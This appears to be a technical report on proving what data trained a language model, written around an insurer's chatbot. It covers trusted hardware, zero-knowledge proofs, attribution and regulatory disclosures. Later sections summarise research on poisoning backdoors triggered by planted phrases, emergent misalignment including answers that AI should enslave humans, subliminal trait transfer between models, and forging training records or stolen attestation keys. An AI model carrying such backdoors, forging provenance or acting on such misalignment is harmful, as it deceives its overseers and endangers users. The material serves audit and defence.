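An auditor who replays the run has to see the letters, so the insurer could require the auditor to work on its premises. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the checker normally holds only digests and the owner supplies the data and weights on a secure cluster during the check. If nobody outside the company may see the data even under those conditions, the next option is trusted hardware.

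A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects programs and data even from the operating system, as *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains. Intel, AMD and Arm have offered these environments on ordinary processors for years, and Nvidia has extended them to graphics processors. The hardware attestation that can identify a served model also works for training. The processor signs digests of the training program, the base model, the corpus and the finished weights.

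The checker then needs the program's source code and the signed digests, but none of the letters. The program can reject any file that isn't in the manifest, which gives the checker direct evidence that nothing was secretly added. Somebody still has to read the code carefully, because if it contains a line that downloads extra text, the attestation will be genuine even though the model was trained on that text.

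Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs with and without confidential computing on the same machine with Nvidia B200 processors. The protection slowed the running of a language model by 1 to 3% with the right configuration, but by 30 to 40% with standard software settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in the technology.

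Those percentages are for inference, and the overhead is different for training on several processors. Asad and Grunseid separate a fixed delay for each operation that involves the host computer, which matters less with large batches, from a delay that grows with the share of each step spent on encrypted traffic between graphics processors. The insurer's eight processors have to combine their gradients at every step. If this took 10% of the time and encryption doubled that time, training would take 10% longer, and if it took 30%, training would take 30% longer. The insurer would have to measure this share on its own system before the run.

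The arrangement depends on a private key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts one can run any program on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the approved program ran in a protected environment, and the checker can't tell the difference. The chipmaker can revoke the key once the theft is known. A dated log entry is weaker evidence for earlier statements than it is with an ordinary signing key, because the owner under suspicion has the best access to the chip and may have extracted the key years before anyone noticed. Renting processors in another company's data centre makes extraction harder, as long as the two companies don't collude. An auditor can also replay a few random intervals, since a stolen key doesn't help anyone pass an exact replay.

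### Proofs that reveal no data

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the private numbers in it. The checker doesn't have to trust a chipmaker or see any letters. The proof's value depends on exactly which rules it covers, and systems with similar names cover very different ones.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes the more complete kind of proof, which covers a chain of training steps from a public starting model to the released one. For each step, the proof shows that the optimizer, run with the declared settings on some batch of examples from the committed dataset, produced the recorded change to the weights. The owner can hide which examples it used and still prove that it respected limits, such as a cap on medical examples. A trainer who used an unlisted example or skipped a step could not produce a valid proof,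 except by breaking the cryptography or staying within the allowed rounding errors.

The method is practical only for adapters, since proving changes to all the weights still takes too much computation. The paper reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, on a server with two to four graphics processors. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under 0.2 seconds. If the insurer used rank-8 adapters, three passes over its 40,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 1,875 steps. Proving those steps would take almost nine hours, compared with 17 minutes for the training itself.

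Those times may not apply to a model of the insurer's size. The experimental set-up doesn't include the base model's name or number of parameters, but it lists a batch of 64 examples, each padded to 2,048 tokens. If one proof covers such a batch, the system proves about 7,800 tokens per second, including the backward pass. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one processor, for a model with 17 billion active parameters, and that covers only the forward pass. Either the base model was much smaller, or the proof covers less of the calculation than the description suggests.

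Older systems were far slower. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), one called Kaizen needs 882 seconds for each training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier, so 1,875 iterations would take 19 days. *zkLLMPoT* saves time by certifying the outcome of training rather than every step, so it is of limited help to an owner who has to show which documents went into each step. Its benchmarks use the dimensions of real models but synthetic inputs.

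*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids proving the training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset. The provider fine-tunes a model and commits to the difference between the new weights and the old. The provider then proves that the authority signed the description, that the committed difference equals the new weights minus the old, that certain check values combine this difference with numbers derived from the signed description, and that the proof belongs to a particular question and answer.

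Nothing in that list requires the dataset to have produced the difference. A provider could receive the hospital's signed description, train on other data, and still calculate all the check values correctly. *ZKPROV* claims to guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the authorized data. But its soundness theorem defines a forgery as a proof based on a description that the authority never signed, so it does not cover this provider, whose description is signed. *ZKPROV* therefore proves that the provider has attached a signed dataset description to particular weights, which is close to what an ordinary signed attestation asserts, with more privacy.

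The proof is correspondingly quick to produce. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical examples, and report that proving on a laptop took 0.8 seconds for 8 layers and 1.5 seconds for 32. These figures need checking, because the paper gives the same times for one, two and three datasets as for 8, 16 and 32 layers. A comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds.

| Method | What the checker sees | Reported cost | What the checker has to trust |
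|---|---|---|---|
| Segment tests (Choi and colleagues) | Data, code, all checkpoints | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | That patterns from small experiments hold, and that nobody has a better attack |
| Random replay (Xia and colleagues) | Step records, and the checkpoints and batches for the chosen intervals | Training 13–50% slower, plus the replays | That the draw was unpredictable and covered the right intervals |
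| Trusted hardware | Program and digests | 1–3% for inference, more with heavy traffic between processors | The chipmaker, the chip's key and the program |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Digests, settings and proof | 17–31 seconds per step, for adapters | The proof system and its allowance for rounding |
| *ZKPROV* | Commitments and proof | Seconds to two minutes | The authority, and the provider's word that it trained on the data |

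When a contractor does the fine-tuning, the insurer should replay all of it itself. If a customer distrusts the insurer, the best evidence is a full replay by an auditor both sides accept. Trusted hardware is the fallback if no such auditor may see the letters. Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet ready for the insurer's continued pretraining, which changes all 8 billion parameters.

### Proving that nothing else went in

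A customer who objects to the use of her letter wants to know whether the insurer trained on it. To show that it didn't, the insurer has to prove that it used nothing outside the 12 million documents on its list. This is a stronger claim than that it used the documents on the list.

A full replay can show that the listed documents alone turn the base model into the released weights. This rules out the letter's use in the run only if no other list could have produced the same weights, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that different lists can do so.

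Thudi and colleagues found that two datasets with no documents in common can lead to the same weights, up to a small error per step of the kind that hardware noise causes. This can happen because training averages the changes that the documents in a batch would make to each weight. Suppose the customer's letter would change one weight by 4 units and another document would change it by 2, so the average is 3. Two other documents that each change it by 3 have the same average, so the insurer could train on the first pair and record the second. In a real model, the averages would have to match for all 8 billion weights, so a forger looks for a batch that comes close. Thudi and colleagues concluded that nobody can establish from a model's weights alone that it is free of a document's influence. The owner needs auditable evidence of how it carried out the training.

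This forgery works only if the checker accepts small differences and the forger can search for a substitute batch after seeing the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes exact forgery, which has no error, from approximate forgery, and the two published attacks it discusses are approximate.

Even approximate forgery is often easy to spot. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors that existing attacks leave with the differences between honest replays. The errors were several orders of magnitude larger when the forger replaced a whole batch. When the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 2,000, some errors were just as conspicuous, but others were close to those of an honest replay. The customer's complaint is about a single letter, so a checker who allows for hardware noise could miss the substitution that concerns her.

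Bit-exact replay allows no small differences that a forger could exploit, and a prior commitment prevents the forger from searching for a false record that passes. If the corpus's Merkle root determines the order of the documents, replacing one letter changes the root, the order and the batches throughout the run. To pass, the false corpus in its own order would have to produce identical weights and optimizer states. No published attack comes close to achieving this. Choi and colleagues give reasons to think such a forgery is infeasible, but they describe their protocol as a starting point and not as provably secure.

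An auditor can give this answer only for the intervals they replay. The proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also accept each value if it falls within a small range, to allow for rounding. The dataset commitment stops a trainer from openly using an unlisted example, but any system with such a tolerance leaves open whether an approximate forgery could fit inside it.

Even if a replay reproduces the whole run perfectly, the letter could still have influenced the model in two ways. It may have been in the base model's training data, which the replay doesn't check. The insurer could also have trained a separate model on the forbidden letters, had that model write 15,000 fine-tuning examples, and truthfully listed those examples as the work of an outside model. Every digest would match, and every proof of the fine-tuning would be valid. To rule this out, the checker would need the same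 evidence for the model that wrote the examples, and then for any model that had written text for that one. Tests that guess from the weights whether the letter was in the training data can't settle the matter either, because their error rates are rarely known.

The insurer can therefore prove only a statement about its own run, such as "Training the base model a91f on the documents under this root, and on nothing else, produces the weights b40f."

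## What the record can and cannot say about behaviour

A proof that training on certain documents turned the base model into certain weights doesn't show what the model will tell a customer. The insurer can answer some questions about its model from the training record. For others, the record only narrows the search, and for the rest the insurer has to test the model or watch it in use.

| Question | Use of the record | What the insurer finds there |
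|---|---|---|
| Which of our models trained on this withdrawn dataset? | Lookup | The digest of every affected model |
| Which outside model wrote these examples? | Lookup | Its name and version, the dates and the prompts |
| Is this exact text in our corpus? | Lookup | A match, or none |
| At which step did this error appear? | Narrows the search | The checkpoints to test |
| Which document taught the model this claim? | Narrows the search | The documents used in the suspect step |
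| Could another model have passed on a hidden trait? | Narrows the search | The models that wrote training text, and their base models if known |
| Why did the model write this sentence? | No answer | Only the versions of the model and data |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | No answer | Only the tests it has passed |
| Will it advise customers correctly next month? | No answer | Only its past scores |

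### Tracing a wrong answer about cover

Suppose a customer asks the insurer's chatbot whether her home policy covers damage from a pipe that has leaked slowly behind a wall for months. The chatbot replies that it does. Her policy excludes gradual leaks, so the insurer rejects her claim, and she complains. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The engineer should start with the request, because the fault may have nothing to do with training. The reply also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions the software places before every conversation), the earlier messages, any documents the software retrieved, and the results of any tools the model called, such as a lookup of the customer's cover. The training record contains none of this, so the insurer needs to log it separately for every reply, along with the model's digest and the sampling settings. If the software retrieved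 last year's policy, which did cover gradual leaks, the model may have summarised it correctly. The log will contain personal data, so it needs its own access rules and deletion dates.

In this case the software retrieved nothing and called no tools. The engineer sends the logged request to the released file, 03aa, 200 times and gets the wrong answer 124 times. She then tries the earlier checkpoints. The first two can't yet hold a conversation, so she also needs a measure that works on all five. She gives each one the words "Under this home policy, damage from a slow leak is" and compares the probabilities of "covered" and "excluded" as the next word.

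| Checkpoint | Wrong replies out of 200 | "Covered" as a share of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| a91f, base model | Not usable | 55% |
| b40f, after continued pretraining | Not usable | 12% |
| 7c1e, after supervised fine-tuning | 122 | 58% |
| e25d, after preference tuning | 128 | 60% |
| 03aa, after quantization | 124 | 59% |

The model apparently learned the exclusion from the insurer's policies and lost it in the fine-tuning. The small differences between the last three rows mean little, because even two checkpoints with the same error rate would have counts that differ by ten or more about a third of the time.

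The engineer now has to search 40,000 examples instead of 12 million documents. She finds 180 that mention leaks, of which 35 tell the customer that gradual damage is covered. The outside model wrote 31 of the 35. To test whether the 35 examples caused the error, she fine-tunes b40f again without them, which takes about 2 GPU-hours, and once more without 35 examples picked at random. If wrong replies drop to 10% in the first case and stay near 60% in the second, the 35 examples are very probably the cause.

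If the error had appeared during continued pretraining, the ten checkpoints saved in that run would have narrowed the search to a tenth of the corpus, or about 1.2 million documents. The log of document identifiers would have shown which ones.

An error can appear at a later training step than the one whose data caused it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a hidden behaviour in a model through its pretraining data and then fine-tuned the model on clean examples. The behaviour rarely appeared after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. After the clean fine-tuning, 92% of the test prompts triggered it at least once in 32 attempts, so an engineer who only compared checkpoints would have blamed the clean examples.

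She can check for this by running the same fine-tuning on the original base model, a91f. If the error appears there too, it doesn't depend on the insurer's own corpus, but it may still depend on the supplier's unknown data.

### Finding the documents behind an answer

The search for leaks worked because the error had an obvious subject. When a fault's subject is less obvious, the engineer can use training-data attribution, which estimates which training documents influenced an output. The three kinds of attribution method measure different things.

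Text matching looks for passages in a reply that also occur word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for models whose training data is public. The system sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can find a phrase quickly, as in a dictionary. For each position in the reply, it finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the data. It keeps the longest and rarest of these, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation.

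The system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per reply, using a server with 40 terabytes of fast storage. At the same ratio, the insurer would need about 52 gigabytes for its 6 billion tokens. GPT-4o graded the results for relevance from 0 to 3, and the top document averaged 1.82. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the reply. A standard phrase such as "escape of water" might match thousands of policies.

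Small edits also break up the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Changing the names, dates and amounts in a letter would cause the same difficulty.

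A second approach is to train a program to recognise likely sources. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine models on them. They asked the trained models questions and used a ranking program to search for the article behind each answer. To stop the program from relying on the topic alone, they added decoy articles on the same subject with the answer removed or changed.

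For plain questions, the right article was among the program's first ten guesses 77.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the best ordinary search method. For indirect questions, the figures fell to 17.7% and 12.0%. The insurer's corpus has about 3,400 times as many documents as the test had articles, and many repeat the same clauses, so there may be no single right document. Li and colleagues present the ranking as a list for a person to inspect and don't claim that the top document caused the answer.

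Influence functions do address causes. They estimate how an output would change if the owner had trained without a given document. For a document z among n documents, the estimate is

Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the model's loss on the wrong answer and L(z) is its loss on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L(z) show how each loss would change if every weight moved slightly. The matrix H shows how the slope of the average training loss over all n documents changes as the weights move. A positive result means the wrong answer would be less likely without the document.

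For the insurer's 8-billion-parameter model, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so any practical version of the method has to approximate it. The method also needs a gradient for every document. Computing these for the whole corpus would take about as long as the continued pretraining, 200 GPU-hours, and storing them uncompressed would take 192 petabytes. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training data with trillions of tokens. But computing gradients for the 40,000 fine-tuning examples takes less than one GPU-hour, so the method becomes practical once the search has been narrowed to fine-tuning by comparing checkpoints.

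The formula assumes that training converged to a minimum of the loss and that removing a document changes the weights only slightly. Large language models often don't meet the first condition, so the insurer should test the estimates by retraining. It could pick 50 random halves of the fine-tuning examples, train a model on each, and check whether the estimates predict which models give the wrong answer. This would take about 50 GPU-hours, compared with 5,000 for the same test on the continued pretraining.

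Removing one document at a time can mislead. If 4,000 policies contain the same clause, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they taught the model the clause. The engineer would have to remove the whole group to see its effect.

Retraining results also vary by chance, because the same data with a different random seed gives a different model. Suppose the rate of wrong replies varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If a group of examples raises the rate by 12 points, the engineer needs about six runs with the group and six without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If it raises the rate by only 3 points, she needs about 64 of each, which would take 256 GPU-hours in total. Using the same seed for both versions doesn't remove the chance variation, because a small change early in training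 grows with every step, so each pair of runs still gives only one random sample of the effect.

Li and colleagues retrained their ranking program with three seeds and found that its scores varied by about one percentage point. That shows the program is stable, but not that retraining a language model without the top-ranked document would change the model's answer.

### 250 poisoned documents

Even with a complete list of the training documents, the insurer may miss the few that matter most. An attacker can poison a corpus by adding documents that teach the model a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of these documents even when the corpus contains more clean text.

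Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents were designed to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest training set, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

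Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

In the insurer's corpus, 250 documents would be one in every 48,000. Someone who read 1,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. The manifest could list all 250 with correct digests, sources and dates, and the signature would be valid.

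These experiments have limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. In a related test, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Hu and colleagues did test this, with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. When the trigger was text that could occur in an ordinary request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare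 string of characters, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

The poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones on general benchmarks, so they would have passed an evaluation gate based on such scores. The 0.1% share came to 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in 250 of the gibberish documents. But the attack sometimes worked on the largest model at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

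The insurer can't find a backdoor from the manifest alone, but once somebody has identified the poisoned documents, the engineer can use it to look up every model that trained on them and find the last checkpoint before the first poisoned document entered the run. She can then replay the training without them, as she would for a deleted letter. The record of sources may also show that all 250 came from one website, in which case she should quarantine everything else from that site. If the poison was in the base model's data, the insurer can't remove it this way and would need a repaired base model or a different one.

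### Narrow training with broad effects

An owner can know exactly what is in the data and still be surprised by what the model learns from it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, each containing a security flaw with no comment on it.

The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humans, an effect known as emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers wanted), while the original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

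Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

Other researchers have found the effect with data closer to the insurer's. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. If some of the insurer's 40,000 examples nudge customers into dropping valid claims, the model might also give harmful answers on other subjects.

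Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across random seeds in only two of 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible, which is somewhat reassuring for the insurer. But Betley and colleagues cite work that found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that part of the effect may come from quirks of the datasets and the way researchers test for it.

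The results depend heavily on the test. Betley and colleagues' model gave more misaligned answers when they asked it to answer in a format that resembled code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Some models had similar overall rates but behaved very differently. The insurer should therefore score each kind of behaviour separately, and test with the system prompt and answer format that customers will encounter.

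Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the problem. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model every 10 steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, while their coding skill continued to improve. They concluded that stopping early is not a simple remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it often works. In their tests with medical data, it prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

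The insurer can investigate this on its own model if it saves enough checkpoints. Its fine-tuning has 1,875 steps, so saving the weights every 10 steps would produce 187 files, or about 3 terabytes. The engineer could then find where misaligned answers begin and roll back to an earlier checkpoint. If none is both safe and good enough, she can return to b40f, the checkpoint before fine-tuning, and fine-tune again without the suspect examples. She can also use the dataset's digest to find every other model trained on those examples.

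### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

The 15,000 examples from the outside model raise a different worry, because a model can pick up traits from text that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

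Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues generated number sequences with a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models. The rate was about 8% for a student trained on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems, after the researchers had kept only the correct and harmless-looking ones.

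The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose both models start from the same weights and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. To a first approximation, its outputs on any given text change by JΔ_T, where J is a matrix that shows how the outputs depend on the weights. If the student now takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ_T. The inner product of the two changes is then proportional to

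Δ_T · JᵀJΔ_T = |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

So the student can't move against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The argument doesn't hold if the student has a different base from the teacher, because J and the starting weights are then different. It also covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be in a full training run.

Later studies disagree about when this matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An insurer that tests its model with one system prompt and serves it with another could miss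 a trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. They also found weak transfer between models with different bases. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs produced a student that acquired the teacher's preference more strongly than any comparison student, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A different base therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

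*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models, each trained on text from the one before. The traits faded or held steady except in a few runs, where they grew stronger and the quality of the model's writing fell.

For the insurer, the most useful entries in the record are the exact version of the outside model and its base model. If the outside model shares a base model with the insurer's own, the engineer should test for unwanted traits with particular care, even if every training example looks harmless. She may have to ask the supplier which base model it used, since suppliers of commercial products often keep this secret. Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from.

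If the outside model turns out to be misaligned, the engineer can find every model trained on its text, go back to b40f and fine-tune on the other 25,000 examples. If the insurer used an adapter, keeping it may also help, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

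### How far data can predict behaviour

Inspecting the data is still useful. Training data often predicts behaviour on the task it covers. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, though the original model rarely did. The wider effects are also becoming easier to anticipate. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, so an owner who finds similar text in the training data has good reason to test the model for emergent misalignment.

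A computer can also find patterns that a human reader would miss. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences, then generated random sequences whose first numbers had the same frequencies. These transferred 40 to 92% of the preference in the Pythia family of small models, but only 5 to 36% in the OLMo family. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a method that recovers a teacher's hidden trait from the text it generated. An owner could run such checks before training.

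In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report some success in predicting how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. They based their predictions on the model's internal activity, recorded before the fine-tuning as it read the test questions.

The same experiments show why data alone isn't enough to predict a model's behaviour. The flawed code had very different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it, so a filter that read only the answers would have rated the two datasets the same. Most of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested didn't become consistently misaligned, so the model matters as well as the dataset. Cleaner pretraining data may not protect a model either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which models with four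 kinds of pretraining data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been least misaligned beforehand.

The insurer can inspect the training data to decide what to test, and it can measure how accurate its predictions are. Before each run, the engineer writes down which behaviours she expects the new data to change and by how much, and signs this forecast with the rest of the record. After the run, she compares the forecast with the test results. After 20 releases, the insurer would have some evidence of how often its staff can predict a model's behaviour from its data.

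## How frontier developers' disclosures compare

The insurer's record contains 12 million digests, a log of every processing step and a signed statement for each round of training. For a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, the public gets a form of about seven pages. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fill it in because EU law requires it, and a California law requires a similar summary. Before these laws took effect, developers normally published a paragraph. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the one for Claude 4, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and text that Anthropic generated itself.

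### What the two laws require

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The provider must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission intends as a "common minimal baseline". The first part covers the provider, the model and the rough amount of data. The second covers the sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, machine-written data and anything else. The third covers how the provider respects authors' opt-outs and removes illegal content.

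This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and the duty also covers open-source models. If the provider of an older model can no longer find some of the information, it must state and justify the gap in the summary.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their own websites before they release a generative AI system to Californians. The law also covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics. Several go beyond the EU template, including the number of data points, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, and when the developer first used them. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list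 of individual works.

### Field by field

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) both follow the EU template, so their answers can stand beside the insurer's record:

| Field | The insurer | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources | Every document | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
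| Amount of text | 6 billion tokens, listed by source | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Licences | Terms saved for each source | "Partnerships", none named | Some data licensed, no licensor named |
| Machine-written data | Model, version, dates and prompts for 15,000 examples | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed other models | Kinds of model only |
| Fine-tuning data | Every example and preference pair | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
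| Base model | Digest a91f | None, according to OpenAI | "Not applicable" |
| Test results | Signed and tied to file 03aa | No field for them | No field for them |
| Means of checking | Digests, proofs and replay | None | None |

The sizes are very rough. The template has three bands for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It would include both the insurer's 6 billion tokens and corpora more than a thousand times as large. The top band doesn't distinguish 11 trillion tokens from 100 trillion.

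Common Crawl, the one dataset that both companies name, is a periodically updated public archive of web pages. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points out that most providers name the archive without giving the version, so nobody can work out which pages they used. The lab also found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Anthropic's answer in that field includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as research repositories and government resources.

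OpenAI gives the period of its crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015. According to Popular AI, OpenAI says in its California disclosure that it began collecting data around 2018. Both statements could be true if the 2013 date refers to pages in archives that OpenAI obtained from someone else.

OpenAI gives more detail than Anthropic about machine-written data. It names three earlier GPT versions, which would help anyone checking whether a trait had passed from one model to the next. But GPT-5.6 comes in several versions, and OpenAI doesn't say which one it used. Anthropic says only that the text came from speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, including some of its own unreleased models. It doesn't say whether any belonged to another company.

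Some answers name specific sources of data. Anthropic says that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts" and that it may train on its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI says that it may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and that it hired or worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Neither company gives an amount for any of these sources.

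With other developers' summaries, it can be hard to tell which model is covered. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. Google's reason is that every later model in the family is based on Gemini 3 Pro, but if it trained one of those models on extra data, a reader can't tell which. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is clearer. When the company released Grok 4.6, it issued a second version that identifies the new model as a fine-tune of Grok 4.5.

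### One author's question

A journalist may want to know whether an insurer trained its language model on her 2024 article about flood insurance. If the article is on the insurer's list of training documents, an engineer there can send her a proof that she can check herself.

She learns from Anthropic's summary that the company used Common Crawl and a crawler called ClaudeBot. She can search Common Crawl's archives for her article, but she doesn't know which archives Anthropic used. She can also ask her publisher to check the website's access logs for ClaudeBot. A visit to the article's page would show that Anthropic fetched it, but the company may have filtered the article out before training.

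Publishers can use a crawler's name to block later visits, which makes it one of the few disclosures they can act on. AI Accountability Lab found in August that some companies, including Mistral, had left it out.

Outsiders can't check published test results against a particular model file. Frontier developers publish many test scores in their system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, and outsiders can repeat some of the tests through the company's interface. But a different score could mean either that the first test was wrong or that the model has changed.

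### From no frontier summaries to 80 summaries

In January 2026, almost six months after the EU duty to publish summaries of training content began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from six leading developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. Their Mozilla-supported search, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

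Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five using 242 questions. They gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points and weighted important questions more heavily. They then calculated a transparency score, for how clear, complete and consistent the information is, and a usefulness score, for whether readers can find, understand and act on it.

Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, came first with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Bria AI's image generator and the Polish model Bielik scored between 71% and 95% on both measures. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5% respectively. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft had replied that it follows the laws on personal information.

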